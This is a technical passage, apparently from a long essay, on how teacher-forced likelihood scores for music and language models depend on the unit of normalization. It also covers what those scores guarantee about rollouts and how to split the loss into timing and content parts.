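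| Model | Published score (nats) | What the score averages over | Nats per quarter note |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN-NADE, 2012 | 5.56 | Quarter-note frames | 5.56 |
| RNN-NADE, later version | 2.05 | Sixteenth-note frames | 8.20 |
| Coconet, frame-wise | 2.22 | Sixteenth-note frames | 8.88 |
| Coconet, note-wise | 0.436 | Four notes per step | 6.98 |
| Music Transformer | 0.335 | Four notes per step | 5.36 |
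| TonicNet, all tokens | 0.317 | Four notes and a chord label per step | 6.34 |
| TonicNet, notes only | 0.220 | Four notes per step, true chord label given | 3.52 |

TonicNet ranks first among these models by published score, at 0.220, and the original RNN-NADE ranks last. But Music Transformer has the lowest total that covers everything the model had to predict.

### Which unit should a paper report?

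The safest figure to report is the total NLL for a fixed body of music, along with the number of pieces, beats, seconds, frames and tokens in it. Readers can then divide by whichever they need. If only one normalized score is reported, the denominator should be a property of the music that doesn't depend on the encoding.

*Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition* measures loss in bits per beat. Its models predict how long each note lasts and then its pitch, instead of stepping through a grid, so they make about five predictions per beat rather than 48. Loss per prediction would therefore be useless for comparing them with frame-based models, but loss per beat works for both. The best model scored 12.78 bits per beat on pieces other than piano music. Spread over a grid of 48 frames per beat, this would be 0.27 bits per frame.

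Performances have no written beat, so seconds are a more practical unit. Huang, Vaswani and colleagues also trained on recorded piano performances, which they encoded as a list of events such as "start this note" and "wait 50 milliseconds". Their best model scored 1.835 nats per event. A minute of music takes roughly 2,000 events, so this is about 61 nats per second, or 0.61 nats per frame on a grid of 10-millisecond frames.

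Walder reported scores per time step for one experiment and per note for another. In the per-note scores, each note counts once however long it lasts, so a model gets no credit for predicting that a note will be held. The basic model scored 1.32 nats per note on the chorales, where a uniform guess among 88 keys would score 4.48. Scoring per note suits music with complicated rhythms. Walder's collections would have needed 480 frames per quarter note to fit every duration on one grid, and almost all of those frames would have been holds.

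But Walder gave the model the start and end time of every note, so the score covers only the choice of pitch and isn't comparable to a total that includes rhythm. It is also in a different unit from Music Transformer's 0.335, although both papers could call their scores "per note". In Music Transformer's data, a held quarter note counts as four notes, three of which are repeats.

### Bits per byte, and tokens per second

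Language models have the same problem because different models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits the phrase "teacher forcing" into three tokens and another splits it into six, and both give the whole phrase the same probability, for a total loss of 12 nats. The first scores 4 nats per token and the second 2. The phrase is 15 bytes long in either case, so both models score 12 / (15 × ln 2), or 1.15 bits per byte. *Loss Evaluation*, part of the documentation for the language-model training program nanochat, recommends this measure because it doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

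The choice of unit can change a ranking here too. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy measured the perplexity of models from several families on the same collection of Wikipedia text. Mixtral 8x7B scored better per token, with a perplexity of 4.10 compared with 4.74 for Gemma 3 27B, but its tokenizer cut the text into 328,704 tokens and Gemma's into 294,912. Multiplying each token count by the logarithm of the perplexity gives totals of about 464,000 nats for Mixtral and 459,000 for Gemma, which puts Gemma ahead by about 1 percent. Taylor and McCoy express the same correction as a perplexity by dividing each total by the number of tokens that Llama 3's tokenizer produces and exponentiating, which gives 4.99 for Mixtral and 4.90 for Gemma.

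Mixtral's apparent lead came from the token count, but Gemma's margin is too small, on one collection of text, to establish that it is the better model.

Bits per byte also matters when planning how to train a model. ArXivIQ (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, summarises a study by Limisiewicz and colleagues, who trained nearly 1,300 models with different average token lengths. They found that the common rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter was an artifact of particular tokenizers, and proposed a rule in bytes instead. *Where Should AI Compress*, which appears to describe the same study, adds that every model had 8,192 bytes of context during evaluation. This matters because a window with a fixed number of tokens covers less text when the tokens are shorter. Similarly, a window of 100 frames covers less music on a finer time grid, and changing the unit of the score doesn't correct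 for the missing history.

Speech models differ widely in how many tokens they use for a second of audio. A model that averages a loss of 2 nats per token at 50 tokens a second has the same total as one that averages 4 nats at 25 tokens a second, which is 100 nats per second. This comparison is less reliable than it is for text, because the original text can be rebuilt exactly from any text tokenizer's output, while audio tokenizers usually discard some of the sound, and some discard more than others. If one tokenizer drops most of a speaker's intonation, its model has less to predict and can have a lower loss per second without being any better. The quarter-note grid similarly leaves a music model less to predict by dropping the notes between beats.

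### What a converted score leaves open

A finer time grid shrinks one model's per-step lead over another, and converting the scores to a per-second rate restores it. In the made-up melody, the model that had narrowed each new pitch to five candidates leads the holding model by the same amount per second on all three grids.

| Frames per second | Holding model, nats per second | Five-candidate model, nats per second | Lead |
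|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.28 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 7.14 | 4.86 | 2.28 |
| 100 | 9.49 | 7.21 | 2.28 |

The five-candidate model at 100 frames a second has a slightly higher total (7.21 nats per second) than the holding model at ten (7.14). A reader with only those two figures would prefer the holding model, which has learned nothing about melody. The totals share a unit, but the finer grid demands more precise timing. The reader would also need a baseline on the 100-frame grid to tell whether the five-candidate model had learned anything beyond when to hold.

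Boulanger-Lewandowski and colleagues report two baselines for the chorales on quarter notes. Copying the previous frame with some noise had an accuracy of 18.36 percent, hardly better than the 17.88 percent of a NADE that saw no earlier frames. Copying does poorly because chords change so often on this grid. The NADE without history scored 7.19 nats per frame and RNN-NADE scored 5.56, so knowing the past lowered the score by about 1.6 nats per quarter note.

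The holding model's formula can be used to roughly check Music Transformer's score of 0.335 nats per note. On the sixteenth-note grid, with 53 possible pitches, a holding model would reach that score only if each voice changed pitch about once every 24 frames, or six quarter notes. Chorale voices move much more often than that. In the opening of one chorale that Huang, Vaswani and colleagues print as an example, the tenor and bass move in eighth notes. Music Transformer must therefore have learned much more than to hold notes, though its total score doesn't separate what it learned about rhythm from what it learned about harmony.

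Separating rhythm from pitch requires breaking down the loss. *Coupled Recurrent Models for Polyphonic Music Composition* reports a loss of 12.78 bits per beat, which consists of 5.01 bits for durations and 7.76 for pitches, up to rounding. A later model could lower the total by improving only on rhythm, and only the breakdown would show that its choice of notes had not improved.

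## Is the likelihood wrong, or is it being misread?

The likelihood is a sound way to compare models. On average, no model can get a lower total NLL than one that assigns the true probabilities, and a model that has only learned to hold notes gets a higher NLL than one that has also learned the other patterns in the data. Most problems come from using the likelihood for other purposes, such as predicting how a rollout will sound or judging whether a piece of music is good.

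### Overconfidence in holding doesn't pay

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists the logarithmic score, another name for the NLL, as strictly proper.

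Suppose a melody changes at the next frame with probability 0.1. A model that gives the change a probability of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.325 nats for predicting whether the melody changes. A model that gives the change a probability of 0.01 has a slightly lower loss on the 90% of frames where the melody holds, but its higher loss on the other 10% outweighs this, and its expected loss is 0.470 nats.

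Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, the NLL ranks a forecast of 0.1 above a forecast of zero, which has an infinite expected loss. The Brier score, which squares the error in the probability, ranks zero higher. Choosing the NLL therefore means penalizing models very heavily for ruling out things that happen.

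### From true histories to rollouts

Teacher-forced evaluation never looks at a rollout, but its total loss still measures how far the model's rollouts are from real sequences. Let P(x) be the probability that the real source produces a sequence x, and let Q(x) be the product of the model's probabilities at each step. By the chain rule, Q(x) is also the probability that the model produces x when it samples freely. With every average taken over real sequences,

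average total NLL = average of −ln Q(x)

entropy of the data = average of −ln P(x)

excess = average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = KL(P ‖ Q)

The last quantity is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, the average log ratio of a real sequence's probability under the true source to its probability under the model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The identity holds only when the score is a true likelihood, so it doesn't cover Huang and colleagues' frame-wise score.

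In the made-up melody with five likely candidates for each new pitch, the five-candidate model has the true probabilities, so its loss equals the entropy. At 100 frames a second, the holding model's loss is only 0.023 nats per frame higher, but the difference adds up to about 23 nats over ten seconds. The true source is therefore about 8 billion (9.8¹⁰) times likelier than the holding model to produce a given ten-second melody with ten changes.

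The KL divergence measures how much probability the model has taken away from real sequences, but not which other sequences received it. Two models with the same total loss can therefore differ in whether their mistakes sound like plausible tunes or like noise, which a listener would care about.

### How long the guarantee lasts

The excess loss limits how different the rollouts can be. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any one event, such as a piece ending on its home chord.

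With an excess of 0.001 nats per step, the KL divergence is 0.2 after 200 steps, and the bound is √0.1, or 0.32. If 60 percent of real pieces end on the home chord, between 28 and 92 percent of the model's pieces must end there too. After 2,000 steps the KL divergence is 2 and the bound is 1, which holds for any two distributions. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives 0.93 for the same divergence, which is hardly more useful.

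These are upper limits, and a model may do much better, but errors can build up at close to this rate. Suppose each sequence has only one correct continuation, and a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.999. Its excess loss is almost exactly 0.001 nats per step, and the total variation distance is the chance that a rollout contains a mistake.

| Steps | Total excess (nats) | Pinsker's bound | Actual distance in this example |
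|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss a common criticism of language models that uses the same arithmetic. With an error rate of 0.01 per token, the chance of at least one wrong token reaches 0.86 after 200 tokens. The excess loss over those tokens adds up to about 2 nats, so the total loss already includes the compounding. They add that a high chance of error needn't mean the model has learned badly, since a program that checks the model's output and backtracks might still recover the right answer.

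If a model matched real text perfectly, its next-word predictions would be as uncertain, on average, when it continued its own text as when it continued real text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, found a large gap between the two. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real web text, but the corresponding figure for text it generated was 61.2. For an older recurrent model trained on news text, the figures were 58.3 and 93.1. These models are old, but the measurements show that a model can predict the next word of real text reasonably well and still drift far from real text when it generates its own.

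### What imitation learning adds

The example in the table keeps the excess per step fixed as the sequence grows. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, ask what happens if the number of training examples is fixed instead. They call the number of steps in a task its horizon. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's next action in situations that the expert reached, which is the same as teacher forcing.

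The older theory gave a discouraging answer. If the program is trained to minimise its error rate, its possible shortfall in reward grows with the error rate times the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that training with the log loss, the same quantity as the NLL, can remove the horizon from the bound. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, the program's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

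8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

where R is the largest total reward for a run, |Π| is the number of policies (rules for acting) that the program could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a maximum reward of 1, a million possible policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.014 with 95 percent confidence, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

The log loss can do this because minimising it means fitting the probability of whole runs. The proof then considers the chance that expert and learner disagree anywhere in a run. They pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so that chance is the same whichever of them is in control. If it is low on the expert's runs, it is equally low on the learner's, with no added factor for the length of the run.

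The result assumes that the total reward does not grow with the horizon, that the set of policies includes the expert's, and that this set does not become much more complex for longer tasks. A network that uses the same weights at every step usually meets the last condition. Language and music also lack a single correct next step, so the expert has to be modeled as random, and the shortfall then shrinks only as 1/√n. It still does not depend on the horizon if the total reward is capped.

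Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agreed with the theory. They trained programs to copy a simulated walker and an expert player of the Atari game *Beamrider*, and the shortfall didn't grow significantly with the horizon. But it did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex expert, and the expert networks' weights gave this explanation some support.

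A later paper, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), notes an exception for continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Earlier work found that the log loss cannot guarantee good imitation of a deterministic expert when actions are continuous, so success with the simulated walker doesn't show that the log loss works in general.

### When no available model is right

The condition that the set of policies must include the expert's is the hardest to meet in practice. A model that sees only the last chord cannot represent music whose next chord depends on the whole phrase. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that the horizon returns in such cases. Even if some available model is close to the truth, minimising the log loss can select one whose squared distance from the truth is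 larger by a factor that grows in proportion to sequence length. (They measure distance between whole-sequence distributions with the Hellinger distance, which stays finite when the KL divergence doesn't.)

They also proved that any training objective that adds up a loss for each step has this problem in the worst case. Another estimator, which compares models on whole sequences, avoids the problem in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. Foster and colleagues obtained a horizon-free bound for imperfect sets of policies, but only under a stricter measure of how close the best policy must be.

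A model can have the lowest loss and still produce bad samples. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed this in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* by fitting a single bell curve to data in separate clusters. Minimising the KL divergence gave a curve wide enough to cover the data, but much of its probability lay where there was no data. Two other measures of fit gave a narrower curve that covered one cluster well and ignored other parts of the data. The wide curve has a better NLL because missing a real example raises the NLL more than producing an unreal one.

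Mistakes in the data cause a separate problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert whose actions are sometimes replaced by random ones, and a learner that must match the expert's error-free performance. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. If each step has a 1 percent chance of an error, about 13 percent of 200-step demonstrations are free of errors, but only about two in a billion 2,000-step ones are. Letting the learner act and ask the same error-prone expert what to do in the situations it reaches reduces the growth to polynomial.

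This doesn't contradict the KL identity. Likelihood measures how well a model matches its data, including the errors, so a model that reproduces those errors as often as they occur gets the best possible likelihood.

### The excess is hidden inside the loss

Pinsker's inequality uses the excess loss, but a test measures only the total loss, which is the excess plus the entropy of the data. No one knows that entropy for real music or text, so a loss of 2.05 nats per frame could come from a nearly perfect model of unpredictable music or from a poor model of predictable music.

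The total loss is an upper bound on the excess, because the entropy of discrete tokens is never negative, but it is too large to be useful. Music Transformer's loss on the chorales is 5.36 nats per quarter note, so if we substitute the loss for the excess, Pinsker's bound exceeds 1 before the end of the first beat.

*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that models' uncertainty about text kept falling as they were given more history, with no plateau from which to estimate the entropy. As the history grew from sixteen tokens to about 100 kilobytes, their uncertainty about books fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token. Their actual loss exceeded the loss implied by their predicted probabilities by at most 4 percent, so growing overconfidence does not fully explain the fall.

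Comparing two models is easier than measuring how good one is, because the entropy is the same for both when they are tested on the same data, and it cancels when one total loss is subtracted from the other. Apart from sampling error, the model with the lower loss also has the lower KL divergence. The entropy can also be known in special cases, as with the made-up melody, or when one model learns to imitate another whose probabilities are available.

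A lower KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a model is better for a particular job. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve problems on graphs and tested whether at least one of N attempts was correct. The models could get worse at this test during training even as the KL divergence kept improving. For large N, a better predictor of success was how often a correct response was at least N times less likely under the model than in the data. The KL divergence averages over all responses, so it can improve even while the group of responses that the model almost never produces is growing.

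The KL divergence also grew in proportion to sequence length, while the other measure, which Chen and colleagues call the coverage profile, did not. A model with a large total excess on long sequences may therefore still be useful, and a small excess per step doesn't prove that a model is good.

### A good score from a model that mostly produces noise

Theis and colleagues describe an extreme case, a mixture model whose free-running samples are pure noise 99 percent of the time. For each whole sequence, it samples from a good model with probability 1 percent and from noise otherwise. It still gives every real sequence at least one hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its total loss on a sequence is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's.

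If 99 percent of the chorales sampled from RNN-NADE were replaced with noise, its loss would rise by at most 0.036 nats per frame over a 128-frame chorale. Its sixteenth-note score would go from 2.05 nats per frame to at most 2.09, which is still lower, and so better, than Coconet's 2.22.

The mixture's loss is only slightly higher than the good model's because each prediction is conditioned on the true history. Uniform noise over 53 pitches in four voices has a loss of 15.9 nats on any chord. If the good model's loss on the opening chord is 8 nats, seeing that chord shifts the odds on the good model from 99 to 1 against to about 27 to 1 in favour. After another true chord or two, the mixture predicts almost exactly as the good model does, so nearly all of the extra loss falls at the start of the piece.

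The same reasoning limits what the example proves. Given a few bars of real music as a prompt, the mixture would also continue them well, and Theis and colleagues note that it could still do well at tasks such as filling in missing parts of an image. It fails only when it has to generate without a prompt. If it instead chose between music and noise afresh at every frame, the loss could rise by as much as 4.61 nats per frame, which would show up immediately in the score.

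Replacing the noise in this example with copies of training pieces would make 99 percent of the samples sound convincing, with the same small loss in likelihood. A model that only stored training pieces would also produce good samples, but it would assign very low likelihood to new pieces. Theis and colleagues conclude that likelihood and sample quality are largely independent for high-dimensional data, and that researchers should test a model on its intended task.

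### Accuracy offers less protection

Accuracy has no guarantee like the one the KL identity provides. In the made-up melody at 100 frames a second, always guessing a hold gives the best possible accuracy, but the rollouts are then one endless note. Only about one in 23,000 ten-second stretches of a real melody of this kind holds a single note throughout, so the rollouts are almost as different from real melodies as they can be.

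The same predictor's infinite NLL is a harsh penalty for a model that is usually right, but it reflects the fact that the model can produce almost no real melodies.

When each step has only one right answer, accuracy provides a weak guarantee. The chance of at least one mistake is no more than the error rate times the number of steps. With 99 percent accuracy, that limit reaches 1 after 100 steps, or one second of the melody.

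### Rating a piece is a different task

Properness concerns comparisons between forecasts of the same events. Using one model's likelihood to decide which of two pieces is better compares one forecaster's scores on different events. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different situations mix up a forecaster's skill with how predictable the situation was. A weather forecaster can score better in one season than another because the weather is easier to predict.

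A piece of music can likewise get a low loss by being easy to predict. At ten frames a second, the holding model's average loss on ten seconds of the made-up melody is about 71 nats, but its loss is about 10.5 nats if the melody stays on one pitch throughout. The five-candidate model, which has the true probabilities, also gives a single held note a higher probability than any other sequence with the same first note. That likelihood is correct, but it doesn't make the held note a better tune.

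Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Noise Lowers the Loss*, found something similar in large music models. They took 15-second clips, which the models represent as 750 time steps, and replaced 0.1 to 4 seconds of each, starting five seconds in, with white noise as loud as the music. They used 20 songs from the training data of the MusicGen models, 140 clips generated by one of those models, and 78 classical pieces. They measured the teacher-forced loss on each clip with and without the noise.

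Short bursts of noise left the loss almost unchanged, and longer ones lowered it. Across the combinations of model, dataset and noise length, the correlation between noise length and the change in loss was stronger than −0.85. The pattern was similar for another model, YuE, on training songs and classical pieces. For clips YuE had generated, noise length made no significant difference, but every noisy clip had a lower loss than the clean original.

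The loss at each step explains the result. It jumped for about a tenth of a second when the noise began, then fell below its level for the music and stayed low until the noise ended. It was unstable for a while after the music returned. The models predicted the noise poorly at first but then well, so in a long burst the low loss that followed more than offset the initial jump.

Li and colleagues call this the "Context Amnesia Effect" because the models seem to lose track of the earlier music. The name may overstate what the experiment proves. Under teacher forcing, the noise becomes part of the true history, so a model that retained all of the earlier music could still reasonably predict more noise. The mixture of music and noise behaves the same way, since a few frames of either are enough to change its next prediction.

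In a second test, Li and colleagues changed the order of the music within a stretch of the clip. The results are harder to explain by the fact that noise is easy to predict. Shuffling short stretches caused a spike in the loss, but shuffling longer ones left the overall loss close to its original level, even though it damaged the music's structure more. The loss evidently depended much more on local sound than on the order of longer passages. Li and colleagues suggest looking at the shape of the loss curve, especially the jump at the start of a disturbance, instead of the average loss. Their experiments show that the loss jumps when a disturbance begins, but not that the size of the jump tracks how good listeners think a piece is.

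Text generation has a related problem. Li and colleagues cite work by Holtzman and colleagues showing that choosing words to maximise likelihood produces bland, repetitive text. Repetition can occur even when the probabilities are perfect. In the made-up melody, always picking the most probable next pitch never produces a change, while sampling from the same probabilities produces one about once a second.

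## Can the score be repaired while keeping the true history?

An evaluator can show a model the true history and still test whether it has learned to do more than repeat the last frame. The most reliable way is to report two parts of the loss separately, one for predicting when a change happens and one for predicting what the change is. Scoring only the frames that change favours models that always predict a change, although it looks simpler.

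### Counting only the frames that change

To remove the repeat baseline's advantage, Crestel and Esling proposed event-level accuracy, which counts only the frames where the orchestral part changes. The baseline still scored highest, at 50.70 percent, while the best trained model, the conditional RBM, scored 27.67 percent.

Copying does well because most of the notes can stay the same when a frame changes. *A Database Linking Piano and Orchestral MIDI Scores* (Crestel, Esling and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a five-note chord in which one note changes. Repeating the old chord gets four notes right, includes one that has stopped and misses one that has started, so its accuracy is 4/6, or about 67 percent. In general, if k of n notes are replaced, copying scores (n − k)/(n + k). The baseline would score its 50.70 percent if about a third of the notes changed at every event. That is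 plausible for orchestral music, where several instruments often sustain a chord under a solo.

Event-level accuracy may also have ranked the trained models in the wrong order. The factored gated conditional RBM scored 25.80 percent, just below the plain conditional RBM. When Crestel and Esling blanked out the piano part, the factored gated model's accuracy fell to 1.15 percent, while the plain model still scored 17.80 percent. The plain model was therefore mostly continuing the orchestra's own past, although the task was to orchestrate the piano part. Crestel and Esling thought the factored gated model's orchestrations might sound better.

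The measure also ignores rhythm. This does little harm here because the piano part largely determines when the orchestra changes. A model that composes without such a guide also has to generate the timing of changes, which the measure would not score.

### Scoring changes and holds side by side

Ycart kept the probabilities and reported two averages for each model. Transition cross-entropy is the average loss on frames that differ from the one before, with each frame's loss divided by the number of piano keys that changed. Steady-state cross-entropy is the average loss on the other frames.

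At 10 milliseconds, the LSTM and the repeat baseline had the same F-measure. The LSTM did better on transitions, averaging 4.58 against the baseline's 6.95 (lower is better), while the baseline did better on steady-state frames, averaging 0.088 against 0.164.

The baseline's two scores hardly vary with the time step, because Ycart fixed its confidence in every key at 0.999. Each key that changes adds −ln 0.001, or 6.91 nats, to its loss, and 88 correct keys add 0.088 in total. The LSTM's scores vary a good deal.

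| Time step | Transition cross-entropy, LSTM | Steady-state cross-entropy, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 4.58 | 0.164 |
| 48th note | 3.05 | 0.524 |
| 180 ms | 2.66 | 2.56 |
| 16th note | 2.46 | 1.83 |
| One step per new onset | 2.37 | 4.14 |

A copying rule can reduce its loss on transitions just by being less confident, so a lower transition score doesn't prove that a model knows anything about changes. But the rule's loss on held frames would then rise. If its confidence dropped until that loss matched the LSTM's 0.164, it would still score about 6.4 on transitions. Using separate rates for notes that start and notes that stop would lower that to roughly 5.5, assuming about four sounding notes per frame. The LSTM's 4.58 is well below both, so it had learned something about changes beyond copying.

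Ycart warns that either average can mislead on its own. A model that is uncertain all the time may score as well on transitions as one that is uncertain only when a change is due. The last row of the table illustrates this risk, since it has the best transition score and the worst steady-state score. The comparison between 180 milliseconds and sixteenth notes is more informative. The steps are about equally long, and the LSTM does better on both measures with sixteenth notes, which it couldn't do just by becoming less confident that notes will hold.

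Ycart also combined the measures into a single training loss, which includes a term for whether wrong notes belong to the scale of the piece. On the 48th-note grid, training with this loss lowered the transition score from 3.05 to 2.81 and raised the steady-state score from 0.524 to 0.975, while the ordinary cross-entropy barely changed. But Ycart notes that the combined loss also has a trivial solution, because a model that predicted exactly the notes of the scale at every step would also reach the minimum.

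In a further test, Ycart used the networks to correct the output of a piano transcription system and found no relation between a network's cross-entropy and the quality of the transcriptions. With 40-millisecond steps, the F-measure for notes was 61.2 with a network trained on cross-entropy and 61.6 with the best of 35 versions of the new loss. Such a small gain from the best of so many versions is weak evidence for the new loss.

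### When the chord changes, and to which chord

A transition score still mixes timing with content. A model can have a high loss at a chord change because it didn't expect a change or because it expected a change to the wrong chord. Korzeniowski and Widmer's chord experiment, which used ten labels a second, shows how to separate these two causes.

Their Markov chain's NLL averaged 0.273 nats per frame, with an average of 5.420 on the roughly 4.3 percent of frames where the chord changed and 0.044 on the rest. Changes therefore account for about 0.23 of the 0.273 nats, or 85 percent of the loss. For the LSTM, which averaged 5.219 at changes and 0.046 elsewhere, the share is 83 percent. In an accuracy score, frames where the chord holds dominate instead, and changes can account for at most 4.3 percent of the total.

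The probability of a particular new chord is the probability of a change multiplied by the probability of that chord given a change. The Markov chain conditions only on the current chord, so its probability of a change stays close to the average of 0.043. Its timing loss at each change is therefore −ln 0.043, or about 3.16 nats, which leaves 2.26 of the 5.42 nats for the choice of chord. Korzeniowski and Widmer's separate Markov chain for chord sequences without durations scored 2.28. The two figures should be close, because removing the holds from the first chain produces a model very similar to the second.

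The LSTM's loss can't be split the same way from the published figures, because the model's probability of a change can vary from frame to frame. But if it predicted the timing of changes at least as well as a constant rate would, its loss for the choice of chord was at least 2.1 nats per change. The LSTM that Korzeniowski and Widmer trained on chord sequences scored 1.62. This supports their view that training on frames had kept the network from learning much harmony.

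Their follow-up, *Improved Chord Recognition by Combining Duration and Harmonic Language Models*, builds a system with separate models for when the chord changes and which chord comes next. The duration model is given the times of earlier chord changes and predicts the probability of a change at the next frame. The harmonic model is given the chords with consecutive duplicates removed, so that C, C, F, F, G becomes C, F, G, and predicts probabilities for the next chord. The system multiplies the two probabilities when the chord changes and uses only the duration model's when it stays the same.

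| Part of the prediction | Simplest model (nats per chord) | Best network (nats per chord) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chord comes next | 2.39 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| How long the chord lasts | 4.00 | 2.01 | 1.99 |

Most of the improvement came from predicting when chords change. This is surprising because Korzeniowski and Widmer had argued a year earlier that tempo and other unknowns made the time of a chord change very hard to infer from past labels. The duration network picked up each song's harmonic rhythm, the regular intervals at which its chords tend to change. In one song it kept track of the interval through about 15 seconds without a change. A single NLL per frame would also have fallen, but it wouldn't have shown that most of the improvement was in timing.

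Better scores on each part also led to better chord recognition, and the relationship was roughly linear. But the gains were small. The best pair of networks raised the share of correctly labelled music from 79.5 to 80.5 percent. *Automatic Chord Recognition with Higher-Order Harmonic Language Modelling* (2018), which used the same split with simpler chord models, found that modelling durations helped considerably and modelling chord order helped only marginally.

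An evaluator can make this split for an existing model without retraining it. Let h be the model's probability that the next frame exactly repeats the last one, and let q be its probability for the frame that actually came next. The loss then divides as follows.

| What happened | Loss for when | Loss for which |
|---|---|---|
| The frame repeats | −ln h | 0 |
| The frame changes | −ln(1 − h) | −ln(q/(1 − h)) |

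The two losses in the bottom row add up to −ln q, the ordinary NLL. For music in several voices, finding h usually takes a second pass, in which the evaluator feeds the model the previous chord note by note and multiplies the probabilities.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Every model predicts the holds well, but dropping them altogether creates a problem because the evaluator picks out the changes after seeing what happened, while the model has to predict beforehand.

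*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in forecasts of floods, earthquakes and financial crises. If the public judges forecasters only after a disaster, a forecaster who always predicts disaster will look best. In a simulation, the paper compares a perfect forecaster, who gave the correct bell curve for each observation, with an "extremist" who shifted every curve upward by 2.5. Over all observations, the perfect forecaster had the lower log loss, 1.22 against 5.90. On the largest 5 percent of observations, the extremist scored better, with a log loss of 1.88 against the perfect forecaster's 2.30.

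The log loss is a proper score, but selecting cases by their outcome makes it improper. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan. If the true probability of outcome y is g(y) and the evaluator multiplies the loss by a weight w(y), the forecast with the lowest expected loss is no longer g(y) but

w(y)g(y) / (sum of w(z)g(z) over all outcomes z)

A score that counts only changes gives every change a weight of 1 and every hold a weight of 0. The best forecast under this score gives a hold zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the changes.

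The made-up melody gives an extreme example of this. At ten frames a second, it changes pitch once a second, and each new pitch has five likely candidates. The five-candidate model has the true probabilities. We can compare it and the holding model with a restless model, which gives a change a probability of 0.99 at every frame and divides that evenly among the 49 other pitches.

| Model | Loss on transition frames only (nats per change) | When (nats per frame) | Which (nats per change) | Total NLL (nats per frame) |
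|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-candidate model | 3.91 | 0.325 | 1.61 | 0.486 |
| Holding model | 6.19 | 0.325 | 3.89 | 0.714 |
| Restless model | 3.90 | 4.15 | 3.89 | 4.53 |

On transition frames alone, the restless model scores slightly better than the true probabilities, although it contains no information about the melody and would play about ten random notes a second if it ran on its own outputs. The true model would win easily at two frames a second (2.30 against 3.90) but lose at 100 (6.21 against 3.90). This fits Lerch and colleagues' finding that the dilemma arises when outcomes are hard to predict, because a finer grid makes the exact frame of a change harder to predict.

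Similarly, on the real chord data, a model that always predicted a change and split its probability evenly among the 24 other labels would have a loss of 3.18 nats at changes, far better than the LSTM's 5.219. Ycart's transition cross-entropy has the same weakness. The combined training loss has it too, because it weights the two averages equally, so each rare transition frame counts for much more than each held frame.

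The proper alternatives that Lerch and colleagues discuss include two likelihood scores. The conditional likelihood score is computed only at changes, using the model's probability for what happened divided by its total probability for a change. In the melody this is the "which" column, where the restless model gains nothing from its trick. The censored likelihood score also penalizes the model at each hold for any probability it gave to a change. Because a hold is a single outcome, the censored score for a sequence of frames is identical to the ordinary NLL.

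An evaluator who keeps both the "when" and the "which" losses is still using a proper score, split into two parts. Reporting only the "which" loss would leave timing untested. A model that gave every change a probability of one in a million could still have a perfect "which" loss, but its rollouts would almost never leave the first note.

The total is also hard to beat for deciding which of two models is better. Lerch and colleagues compared statistical tests based on different scores and found that the unweighted log loss detected the better forecaster at least about as often as scores that focus on extremes, and sometimes much more often. The underlying theory applies when one of the two forecasters has the true probabilities, which is never quite the case with music or text. Still, this finding is a reason to use the total for ranking and the split for diagnosis.

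Selecting frames is harmless if the evaluator uses only information available before each frame. For example, scoring only frames that fall on a beat is fair because a model can infer where the beat is. Event-level accuracy in orchestration nearly meets this condition, since the piano part reveals most of the changes in advance.

Systems that predict a single value instead of probabilities need a different remedy, and Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious one. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers one by dividing the range of possible outcomes into regions and splitting the score into matching parts. An evaluator can then focus on the extremes without rewarding exaggeration.

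### Measuring skill against the repeat baseline

Another repair keeps every frame and reports how much a model improves on copying. A skill score is usually

skill = 1 − (model's loss)/(baseline's loss)

so that 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. The mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006 for forecasts of quantities such as monthly sales, works in a similar way. It divides the forecaster's average error by the average error of repeating the last value in the training data, and anything below 1 beats copying.

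For accuracy, where higher is better, the equivalent is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that the model closes. On Crestel and Esling's event-level measure, the conditional RBM's skill is −47 percent. A reader can tell from the negative sign that the model is worse than copying, without knowing how often the orchestra changes.

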